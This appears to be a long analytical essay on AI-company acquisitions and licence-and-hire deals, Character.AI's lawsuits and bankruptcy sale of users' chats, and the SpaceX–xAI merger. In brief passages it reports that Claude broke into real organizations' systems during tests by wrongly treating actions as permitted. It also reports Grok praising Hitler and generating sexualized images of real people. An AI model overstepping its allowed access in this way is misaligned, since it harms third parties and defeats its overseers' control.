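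Apple's and Anthropic's policies on user data conflict. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says the new Siri never stores users' data (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*). That would rule out the records Anthropic wants for catching cyberattackers. Without records, a server can still refuse an obviously dangerous request, but it can't detect that one account has sent two hundred harmless-looking requests that together amount to a break-in. Customer-controlled storage, Anthropic's compromise with businesses, would not work on servers built to delete everything. If Apple owned Anthropic, one of the two policies would have to change, at least for the most capable models. Apple has spent a decade advertising privacy, so I would be surprised if it changed its own.

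The companies also treat bad news differently. Anthropic published an account of how its models had broken into other organizations' systems. Apple's standard statement about its acquisitions, which Oreskovic quotes, is that it generally does not discuss its "purpose or plans". A lab inside Apple could keep testing its models as carefully, but outsiders would probably learn less about the results. China would be another source of friction. Anthropic gave up revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, while Apple depends on China for much of its manufacturing and many of its sales.

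Apple's side of the comparison also has weaknesses. Paul (2024), in *Apple says privacy is a 'core value.' Tim Cook shouldn't compromise it*, points out that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, so Apple profits from the kind of data collection it criticizes. Paul directs a group that campaigns against large technology companies, but the $20 billion figure comes from court documents.

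Claude's customers value different things, and Apple's ownership might not preserve all of them. Someone who switched from ChatGPT over surveillance might be happy with Apple as the owner. Businesses, which bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, want Claude on whichever cloud and device they already use. Apple closed the Android version of the weather app Dark Sky within months of buying it in 2020, although it still sells Beats headphones to Android users. Apple could promise to keep Claude open to everyone, but after WhatsApp, customers would have reason to ask who could enforce the promise.

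### How Apple chose Google

Apple has confirmed only the result of its negotiations. Most of the other public details come from anonymous sources who spoke to Gurman or to the news site The Information.

Gurman reported that in June 2025 Apple's head of acquisitions discussed bidding for Perplexity, an AI search start-up, with Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services. Investors had just valued Perplexity at $14 billion. Apple had not raised the idea with Perplexity's managers. It was partly motivated by an antitrust case that threatened the roughly $20 billion a year Google was paying it for search. In September the judge let Google keep paying as long as the deals were not exclusive, which removed much of the reason to buy a search company.

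Apple's executives also discussed buying Mistral, a French lab, according to Reuters' *Apple internally discussed buying Mistral, Perplexity, the Information reports* (2025). Siegler had guessed that Mistral would cost at least $15 billion. 9to5Mac's *Apple still debating Mistral and Perplexity M&A amid looming Google Search shakeup* says the executives disagreed. Cue favored a large purchase, as he had with Netflix and Tesla, both of which Cook turned down. Federighi believed his own engineers could close the gap. Cook said publicly that he was "very open" to acquisitions, while Apple told bankers it would stick to smaller ones. These accounts mention Anthropic only as a possible supplier, not as an acquisition target.

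The supply talks were more serious. By the end of June 2025 Apple had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to train versions of their models that could run on Apple's own cloud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Apple reportedly considering using tech from OpenAI or Anthropic* (2025) adds that Apple was leaning towards Anthropic. In August Apple also approached Google about a custom Gemini model, according to Siegler's *Apple's Great AI Bake Off*.

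Anthropic's model came out ahead in Apple's internal comparison, according to a Gurman column that Gruber discusses, but Google "made more sense financially", partly because of its search relationship with Apple. Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) gave the expected price.

Reports of Anthropic's price differ. APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* repeats a figure of $1.5 billion a year. In January 2026, Gurman said on a podcast that Anthropic had wanted "several billion dollars a year", with the price doubling annually for three years. Both could be right if $1.5 billion was the fee for the first year. If the fee then doubled twice, three years would cost $10.5 billion, an average of $3.5 billion a year, compared with about $3 billion in total for Google.

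OpenAI may have chosen not to compete for Apple's business. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple, because it was developing its own devices with Jony Ive, the iPhone's original designer.

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement a multi-year agreement under which Apple's next models would build on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple's AI features would keep running on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute. The companies did not disclose the terms. Google later confirmed that it would not receive Apple users' data, according to AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data*.

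Apple showed the result on June 8, at what AFP's *Apple bets on AI again* calls Cook's final developer conference. Siri now ran on a custom Gemini model and Nvidia chips, with a three-tier privacy design. The chips were a notable change, because a year earlier Private Cloud Compute had used servers with Apple's own processors. Google supplies the underlying model, but users deal with an Apple assistant that follows Apple's rules, an arrangement that the title of Lovejoy's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (2026) sums up.

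### Price, quality and safety

Price explains the choice better than anything else in the reporting. Technical quality explains less, since Apple's testers reportedly preferred Claude. The joint statement calls Google's technology "the most capable foundation", but companies rarely announce that they chose the cheaper option. Cult of Mac credits Gemini 3, a strong model released in November 2025, with putting Google back in contention, but Bloomberg reported on November 5, before the release, that the two companies were finalizing their agreement. Apple may have seen the model early.

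There is no direct evidence that Anthropic's safety reputation influenced Apple either way. The joint statement mentions capability and privacy but not safety, and Gurman's sources talked about money. The closest thing to a trust argument came from Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at Cambridge, and it favors Google. He suggested to Kahn and Nolan that Google could offer stronger guarantees on data because it owns its cloud, but he did not claim to know Apple's reasons. Apple also seems comfortable with Anthropic, since Gurman says Apple runs custom versions of Claude on its own servers for product development.

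The reported prices put a rough ceiling on what Anthropic's safety reputation was worth to Apple. If Anthropic asked for $1.5 billion, Apple was unwilling to pay an extra $500 million a year for both a model it preferred and a more careful supplier. If Anthropic wanted several billion, the ceiling is higher and less informative. Apple's search business with Google makes the estimate less certain, because Apple had that relationship to protect. Apple also made its decision before the Pentagon dispute made Anthropic famous for its principles.

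The supplier's reputation probably matters less to Apple because Apple runs the model under its own privacy rules, sets its own limits on what Siri will say and sells the result under its own name. Few customers will ask who trained the model. iPhone users also accepted Google as the phone's search engine for years, despite Google's record on privacy. A bank that buys Claude directly has more use for Anthropic's reputation, because the bank has no comparable brand in AI.

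### Buying, licensing and building

| | Buy Anthropic | License Gemini | Build a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $380 billion in February 2026, about $2.1 trillion in December, before any premium | Reportedly about $1 billion a year | Years of research, chips and data centers |
| Control | Full, if the founders and trustees agreed to give it up | Over Siri's rules and design, but not over Google's research | Full |
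| Speed | Slow to approve, then quick access to a leading model | Five months from announcement to demonstration | Slowest so far |
| Dependence | On Anthropic's staff and its cloud suppliers | On Google | On Apple's own staff and on chip suppliers |

A purchase price and an annual fee are hard to compare directly. If Apple could earn 5% on its money elsewhere, spending $380 billion on Anthropic would cost it $19 billion a year in lost returns. This overstates the cost, because Apple would get Anthropic's business in return. But the licence already gives Apple much of what it wanted for Siri. Under the price formula, ownership would have to add enough value beyond the licence to make up for the staff and customers it drove away.

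Licensing has not been especially quick. Apple planned to release the new Siri in the spring of 2026 and missed that date too. But Apple had already failed to build in-house what it promised in 2024, and a merger agreed in January might still have been awaiting regulatory approval in June.

The main argument against the licence, which Parmy Olson made in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (2026), is that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Google makes phones and the Android software that runs most of the iPhone's competitors. It could raise the price at renewal, or keep its best models for its own products for a few months.

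Apple has some protection because the agreement is not exclusive and Google would risk its place in Apple's browser if it treated Apple badly. Gruber expected Apple to keep the supplier's name quiet so that it could switch without explaining itself. The public announcement made that harder, but few users would notice a change of model if Siri kept working. Switching to Claude would not free Apple from Google entirely, since Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies many of its chips.

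Apple has replaced some outside products with its own and kept others. According to Engadget's *Apple may power Siri with Anthropic or OpenAI models amid AI struggles*, Apple replaced Google Maps with its own maps in 2012, perhaps too early. It never replaced Google's search engine, and its sales did not suffer. Bloomberg reported in November that Apple sees Gemini as an interim solution until its own models are good enough, in which case it would eventually replace Gemini as it did Google Maps.

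Apple's search for chip companies fits that plan. The News International's *Apple is chasing for AI chip startups* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Apple had approached chip start-ups and spoken to bankers because its servers' M2 Ultra processors could not handle heavy tasks. Holt (2026), in *Apple is reportedly shopping for AI chip companies*, gives the same reason. Better server chips would be useful whoever made the model, so buying a chip company would strengthen Apple's position with Google as well as its own research. Apple also has experience with this kind of deal, since its processors grew out of its 2008 purchase of P.A. Semi, a small chip designer.

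Apple is still spending far less than its competitors. Scott (2026) reports in *Rivals Bleed As Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) AI Agent Leak Rattles Anthropic* that Apple's capital spending fell nearly 30% to about $9 billion in its latest fiscal year, while its research spending rose by about $11 billion. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Gurman found an Apple job listing for an agent that could use a computer "the way a capable person does". Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, is pushing Federighi to move faster, and a launch could come in late 2027.

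An agent would change the costs Apple has to weigh, because it uses much more computing power than a question to Siri. Apple's finance chief says the company is at a very early stage of understanding those costs. An agent would also give Apple more reason to care how carefully its supplier tests a model. Apple can filter what Siri says, but a filter may not catch an agent that wrongly treats an action as permitted, as Claude did when it broke into real systems during tests.

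## Deals that take the staff and license the model

In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer licenses an AI company's model and hires its staff, but doesn't acquire the company or take on its customers or promises. Apple's licence to use Gemini is different because the people who built the model still work for Google. Microsoft made the first large AI licence-and-hire deal in March 2024, when it hired most of the team at the chatbot developer Inflection. Amazon and Google made similar deals within five months.

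### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, one of the DeepMind founders who had asked Google for an ethics board, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. Inflection was a public benefit corporation whose product was Pi, a free chatbot meant to be kind and supportive. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* puts Inflection's funding at $1.5 billion in less than two years. Most of that came in a 2023 round that valued the company at $4 billion.

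Microsoft announced on March 19, 2024, that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products.

Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* divides this into $620 million for a licence to Inflection's models and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over Microsoft's hiring of its staff. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still offer the models to others. *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*, by Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes, first reported that Microsoft planned to sell the models on its Azure cloud.

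Investors in a start-up normally get their money back when the company is sold or goes public. Neither happened at Inflection, so it used the licence fee to pay them. Hu and Varghese report in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that the venture firms Greylock and Dragoneer and some other investors would receive 1.5 times what they had put in. At that rate, $650 million would cover only about $433 million of investment, less than a third of what Inflection had raised. The remaining investors must have received less, or Inflection must have used cash it had not yet spent. Hoffman wrote that all the investors would do well. He had an interest on every side of the deal, as a co-founder of Inflection, a director of Microsoft and a partner at Greylock.

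Inflection stayed independent but had few AI researchers left. It switched from serving consumers to serving large companies, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. Its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch in late 2024 that the company had stopped trying to build next-generation models.

Press accounts attribute the price to Inflection's team and models, and none suggests that Microsoft paid for the lab's safety record. Microsoft also had reason to want a second team that spring, because OpenAI's crisis four months earlier had shown how much Microsoft depended on one lab.

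### Adept and Character.AI

Adept built AI agents that operate other software, such as web browsers and spreadsheets. In June 2024, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, along with his co-founders and part of the team. Adept had raised roughly $415 million, but said that continuing to develop its own large models would have meant spending much of its time on fundraising.

Character.AI let users chat with invented or famous characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021 after the company declined to release a chatbot they had built there, partly because of safety concerns. Shazeer later complained that large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun. Cai (2024) reported in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* that both men rejoined Google in August 2024 and that Google took a non-exclusive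 licence to Character.AI's language models.

| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Microsoft, March 2024 | Amazon, June 2024 | Google, August 2024 |
| Reported payment | $650 million | $330 million | $2.7 billion |
| Staff hired | Two co-founders and most of 70 employees | Chief executive, co-founders and reportedly about two thirds of employees | Both founders and reportedly about 30 of 130 employees |
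| Licence (all non-exclusive) | Models, for sale on Azure | Agent technology, models and some data | Language models |
| What stayed behind | A small company seeking business customers | A small team working on agents | A chatbot with about 20 million monthly users |

Google paid by far the most and hired the smallest share of the staff. It mainly wanted Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He left for OpenAI less than two years after the deal.

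The pricing formula from the first section helps explain why large companies like these deals. The buyer pays for people who have already agreed to come, so the loss from departing staff (S) is small at first. The customers stay with the old company, so the buyer has no loss from departing customers (C). Most of the duties the buyer would otherwise inherit (D) stay there too.

### Who keeps the promises

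Inflection was one of seven companies that made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, an event that Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) mentions. Among other things, the companies promised to test models internally and externally before release and to protect them from theft. In May 2024, two months after losing most of its staff, Inflection also signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as Google did. Signatories were supposed to publish a safety framework by early 2025. In 2025, the model-evaluation organization METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks, and Inflection was not among them.

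That did little harm, because the commitments concern frontier models and Inflection had stopped building them. Its former researchers were still building models at Microsoft, which had itself signed both sets of commitments. If Microsoft had signed neither, the researchers could have continued the same work without any public commitments.

A safety framework covers the company that published it, so a buyer that licenses the model can run its copy under its own rules unless the contract repeats the framework's conditions. The departing staff take with them what they know about the model's weaknesses and how to test for them. The old company's promises still stand, but it may no longer have anyone able to carry them out. If its investors have already been repaid, they also have less reason to fund further safety work.

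Mission guardians who control the board can block the licence, which needs board approval, but they cannot stop staff from resigning. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in 2023 when the staff threatened to join Microsoft. If most of Anthropic's researchers left for another company, its trust would still elect a majority of the board, but the board would have few researchers left to oversee.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI

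Character.AI was a harder test than Inflection because its product kept running, with millions of young users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a relationship with one of its characters. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the relationship as romantic and sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, both founders and Google in October 2024.

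Google said it was completely separate from Character.AI and had never designed or managed its technology. Garcia argued that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google, and that Google knew its dangers and had supplied the start-up with computing power. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had aided the harm.

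Setzer died about five months before Google's deal with Character.AI, so the claims against Google depended mainly on its earlier involvement. A buyer that had never employed the founders or worked with the start-up would have been harder to sue. Still, Google spent more than a year in court over a company and product it had not acquired.

The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that they also settled four other cases. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas brought those cases, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026), and the court papers did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports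 that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. As a result, no court ruled on how far a company becomes responsible for a start-up's product by hiring its founders and licensing its models.

State officials could still sue. Kentucky's attorney general did so in January 2026, alleging that Character.AI "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation".

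The loss of staff to Google cannot explain the original failure, because Setzer died while the founders still ran the company. It is less clear how well the remaining company handled the problem afterward. TBPN Digest (2025) says that Character.AI took romantic chatbots off its homepage before the Google deal and was recommending sexually charged ones again by October, but this source summarizes other people's reporting, so the claim needs some caution. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a restriction the founders had never imposed. The company was under heavy pressure from lawsuits and regulators by then, but the case does not support the simple claim that safety declined once the experts left.

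The departures probably mattered more for the technology. Character.AI stopped developing its own large models and adapted freely available ones instead. By May 2026 it had also added advertisements, stricter filters and age checks, and one user told 404 Media that a new model felt "lobotomized". Some of these changes protected young people and others saved money, so users' complaints don't show how much the safety measures alone hurt the company.

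### Bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

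The accounts suggest that operating costs were the larger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays 404 Media's figures from Adams's court declaration. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. It would therefore have lost money even without the lawsuits, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Many employees had quit because they doubted the company would survive.

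The safety failures still made a rescue harder. Barring teenagers from open-ended chats shrank the audience, legal bills used up cash, and a new investor would have had to consider how many more families and states might sue. Adams listed legal costs among the causes of the bankruptcy, but the published figures do not show how large they were.

Bankruptcy let buyers take the product without these problems. Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with claims against the company would then normally seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI stop using its characters, made the opening bid for one group of assets. It offered $20 million, mainly for a permanent,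 non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

Conversations with the chatbots were the most sensitive asset because many users had treated the characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners. In October, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia.

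On November 14, Character.AI chose an opening bidder for the app, models and user data. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day and offered $10 million. The bid also covered the company's advertising accounts (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*). Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

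Harrison Dupré reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million, so the rest was not in cash. Disney paid $20 million for its licence. Together the two bids came to about 2% of what Google reportedly paid in 2024 for its own licence and the founders.

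Character.AI disputes that it is selling chats to a data broker. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says user data will move with the platform so people can keep their accounts and chat histories. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not move. The states' objections may have contributed to that exclusion, which works only if Character.AI knows who is under 18. Some children gave a false age, and an 18-year-old's account may consist mostly of conversations from when they were 15.

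The buyer also promises to maintain "high safety and privacy standards" but doesn't list them. A court hearing on both sales is due on December 7 and 8, so the judge could still add conditions. The states could enforce terms in a court order much more easily than a promise in the seller's announcement.

### Safe Superintelligence and Scale AI

Meta spent the first half of 2025 trying to catch up with the leading labs, and it approached Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company founded to build a safe form of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, where he had voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then changed his mind. SSI promised to sell nothing before achieving its goal, so that its work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion,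 although it had no product.

That June, CNBC reported that Meta had tried to buy SSI and that Sutskever had refused. Meta then hired Gross, SSI's chief executive, and Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting site GitHub. It reportedly also agreed to take a stake in the venture fund the two ran together. In July, Sutskever confirmed Gross's departure and took over as chief executive. He said he was flattered by other companies' interest but wanted to see SSI's work through.

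SSI's founding promise probably helped it turn Meta down. Sutskever had recruited staff and investors who knew they might wait years for a return, so he could refuse a large offer without surprising them. The promise did not bind Gross personally. SSI could stop him from taking its code or confidential results to Meta, but California law generally would not let it stop him from working there.

SSI also lost less than it might have, because Gross was better known as an investor and entrepreneur than as a researcher, and Sutskever stayed. If Sutskever had left instead, SSI would have kept its name and stated goal but lost the person investors were mainly backing. A founding promise can keep a company from changing its purpose while the people who made the promise run it. To protect the work itself, SSI would also need enough other researchers who could continue it without Sutskever.

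In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which supplies the examples and human ratings that labs use to train models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta with a few colleagues to lead its new superintelligence lab but kept his seat on Scale's board. Most of the money went to Scale's existing shareholders. As in the Inflection deal, the buyer hired the company's leader and investors received cash, but Meta received shares instead of a licence.

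Scale's customers included Meta's competitors. A lab that orders thousands of difficult chemistry questions reveals what it is trying to teach its next model. Scale promised to protect customers' data and give Meta no access to it, but within days Reuters reported that Google, its largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but said it had begun doing so months earlier. In July, Scale cut about 200 jobs, or 14% of its staff. Its management blamed overexpansion and changes in the market, so the Meta deal was probably not the only cause.

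Customers trusted Scale for its neutrality, which is different from a reputation for safety, but its experience shows how quickly customers can leave when ownership changes. They left even though Meta had no votes and less than half the shares. Customers knew that Wang now worked for a competitor, and rivals such as Surge and Mercor were ready to take over the work. Anthropic's customers had less reason to worry about Amazon and Google, because many already stored their data with one of those companies and neither had hired Anthropic's chief executive.

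### Google and Mechanize

Google has used licence-and-hire deals repeatedly since Character.AI. In July 2025, OpenAI's exclusive right to buy the coding start-up Windsurf for $3 billion expired, and Windsurf's founders, Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen, joined Google DeepMind with part of their team, according to Fortune (2025). Google paid $2.4 billion in licence fees. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf a few days later.

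In May 2026, Google hired more than 20 researchers from Contextual AI, including its chief executive. The price was $80 million to $90 million according to Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026), and roughly $100 million according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

Google's talks with Mechanize, a start-up of about 35 people that builds practice tasks for coding agents, became public that August. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) describes each task as an instruction, a working codebase, and a grader that decides whether the agent succeeded. Google reportedly offered more than $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence and some of the staff, although investors had valued the whole company at $500 million earlier in the year. SiliconANGLE's *Google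 targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) explains that Google sought the deal because its coding agents had fallen behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Mechanize had no reputation for caution to offer Google. Its stated goal is to automate all valuable work, and Dyos reports in *Fortune* that policy experts and economists have criticized start-ups with that aim for risking mass unemployment. The criticism evidently did not deter Google, which wanted better coding models and did not have to adopt Mechanize's public mission.

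Google completed a deal to hire staff from the startup Mechanize, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese article that relays *Business Insider*. Mechanize's chief executive, Tamay Besiroglu, joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen engineers reportedly did too. The two sides had discussed $1.5 billion, but the article doesn't confirm a final price. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expects to keep operating.

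Some large companies are now competing to buy whole start-ups again. Nvidia, for example, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, and Lessin reports in *Why Big Tech is Suddenly Paying Up for Startups* that OpenRouter, which helps customers switch between AI models, attracted nine potential buyers. But Nvidia also made its licence-and-hire deal with Poolside that summer, so buyers are using both kinds of deal.

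Mechanize now faces a problem similar to Scale's. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that it was working with Anthropic. Any lab that orders practice tasks reveals where its models are weak. Google is not known to own any of Mechanize, which may reassure other labs more than Scale's promises did, but they may still hesitate to reveal those weaknesses to a company whose founder now works on Gemini.

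## SpaceX's merger with xAI

Google wanted Mechanize's staff even though Mechanize had no reputation for caution, but that deal was small. In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought the whole of xAI, a frontier lab with one of the industry's weakest safety records, at a value of $250 billion. Musk also controlled xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

### Terms and reasons

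xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal as Musk looks to unify AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners got a fifth of the combined company. Some xAI executives could take about $75.46 a share in cash instead, according to domain-b's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Record-Setting $1.25 Trillion Deal*.

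Through the merger, SpaceX also acquired the social network X, which Musk had bought as Twitter in October 2022. In March 2025 xAI had acquired X for $33 billion in shares, and Fortune (2026) quotes Musk's explanation that the two companies' futures were "intertwined".

Musk said he was merging xAI into SpaceX to put data centers in orbit. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI as Elon Musk Aims to Build Space-Based AI Data* reports that he called orbital data centers the only viable way to expand AI computing on a meaningful scale. SpaceX later told investors that nobody had tried to operate one. The plan did not strictly require a merger, since SpaceX already launches other companies' satellites for a fee.

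xAI's need for money is a more convincing reason. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX had a profitable satellite network and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Musk on both sides

In an ordinary merger, each board bargains for its own shareholders. Musk held most of the votes at both companies and was chief executive of both, so he could set the terms for both sides. This mattered most to people who owned shares in only one of the companies.

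Suppose SpaceX was worth $1 trillion but xAI only $150 billion. xAI's owners would still get a fifth of the combined $1,150 billion, or $230 billion. SpaceX's owners would lose $80 billion, or 8% of their shares' value. If Musk owned 50% of xAI and 40% of SpaceX (both figures are invented), he would gain $40 billion on his xAI stake and lose $32 billion on his SpaceX stake. With equal stakes he would break even, but he might still want the deal because it kept xAI funded and under his control.

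The usual safeguard is a committee of directors who have no ties to the controlling owner, hire their own bankers and lawyers, and can refuse the deal. A company may also hold a separate vote of its other shareholders or get a fairness opinion, which is a bank's letter stating that the price is financially fair to shareholders. The opinion is the weakest of these protections because the company pays the bank and a wide range of prices can count as fair. In Delaware, a controlling owner who uses neither a committee nor a separate vote may have to prove in court that the price and the process were both fair.

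Musk had faced such a lawsuit before. In 2016 Tesla, his car company, bought SolarCity, a solar-energy company that he chaired and his cousins had founded. Tesla shareholders sued, and a Delaware judge ruled in 2022 that Tesla had paid a fair price but that Musk had been too involved in the process.

SpaceX and xAI had separate law firms for the merger, as Berg (2026) reports in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, but Musk ran both companies. The prospectus for SpaceX's public offering, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), lists the company's dealings with insiders, down to office rent and aircraft maintenance. That list mentions no independent committee, separate shareholder vote or fairness opinion for the merger, though the directors may have used one of these safeguards without disclosing it there. SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy for reviewing insiders'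 deals only when it went public, months after the merger.

SpaceX would also have had trouble finding directors for a committee. Antonio Gracias runs Valor, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI under contracts worth about $20 billion. Donald Harrison is an executive at Google, which competes with xAI. Luke Nosek, who sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it, co-founded PayPal with Musk. SpaceX counts Harrison and Nosek as independent under stock exchange rules, but those rules mainly concern a director's ties to the company rather than to its controlling owner.

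The merger also brought Musk more votes. SpaceX took over a stock award that xAI had granted him in November 2025, and in March replaced it with about 302 million restricted shares carrying ten votes each. He keeps the shares only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds enormous data centers beyond Earth, but he can already vote them, and they carry nearly 5% of the company's votes.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its shareholders will find the merger hard to challenge. Under the bylaws it planned for its listing, only holders of at least 3% of the shares can sue on the company's behalf. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the planned offer price. By comparison, shareholders of a listed Delaware public benefit corporation need only $2 million of shares to challenge how it balances its duties. Under Texas law, SpaceX's shareholders must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct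 or something similarly serious. Musk expected to hold 82.4% of the votes after the offering. Anthropic's founders also control most general votes, but a separate trust elects most of the company's directors.

The merger's terms look less one-sided than the process. In January Tesla disclosed that it had invested $2 billion in xAI's latest funding round. By May it owned about 19 million SpaceX shares, counted after a five-for-one split. If they all came from that investment, Tesla paid $75.46 for each xAI share, the same as the merger price. Investors in that round probably received no premium. Fintool's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Record $1.25 Trillion Mega-Merger Ahead of Blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the merger's $250 billion valuation of xAI a significant step up from the $230 billion at which they had valued it weeks earlier, but the difference is probably just the $20 billion they put in.

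The deal priced SpaceX's shares at about $527 each, 25% more than the $421 at which SpaceX had arranged a sale of existing shares in December. At the December price, xAI's owners would have received about 24% of the combined company instead of 20%. Musk's terms therefore favored SpaceX's shareholders, if xAI's price in the funding round was right.

That price may have been too high. Investors in the round bought preferred shares, which carry extra rights, so applying their price to every xAI share probably overstates the company's value. A tenth of the money came from Tesla, which Musk also runs. The other investors could reasonably have expected him to rescue xAI if it ran short of cash.

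### xAI's safety record

xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. The Decoder explained at the time that an outsider had to assess the company's effect on society every year and that xAI had to publish a report. xAI dropped the status in May 2024, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It never published the expected reports, according to a summary of CNBC's investigation on Dailymotion. A year later, Musk's lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI. SpaceX had no such legal commitment to remove, because xAI had given it up 21 months before the merger.

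xAI did have a safety framework. It published a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version and released that in August. One of its tests measured how often a model lies under pressure, and xAI would accept any rate below one half. It had launched its Grok 4 model that July without a safety report, which it added weeks later. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk has funded, gave xAI a D for safety, while Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+.

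Grok's public failures were better known. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI apologized. The incident evidently did not deter the Pentagon, which about a week later gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, the same amount it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Around the turn of the year, X users had Grok make sexualized images of real people, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January 2026, and xAI restricted the image feature. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. In February, the month of the merger, Ireland's data protection authority began a large inquiry into Grok's use of Europeans' personal data, including children's.

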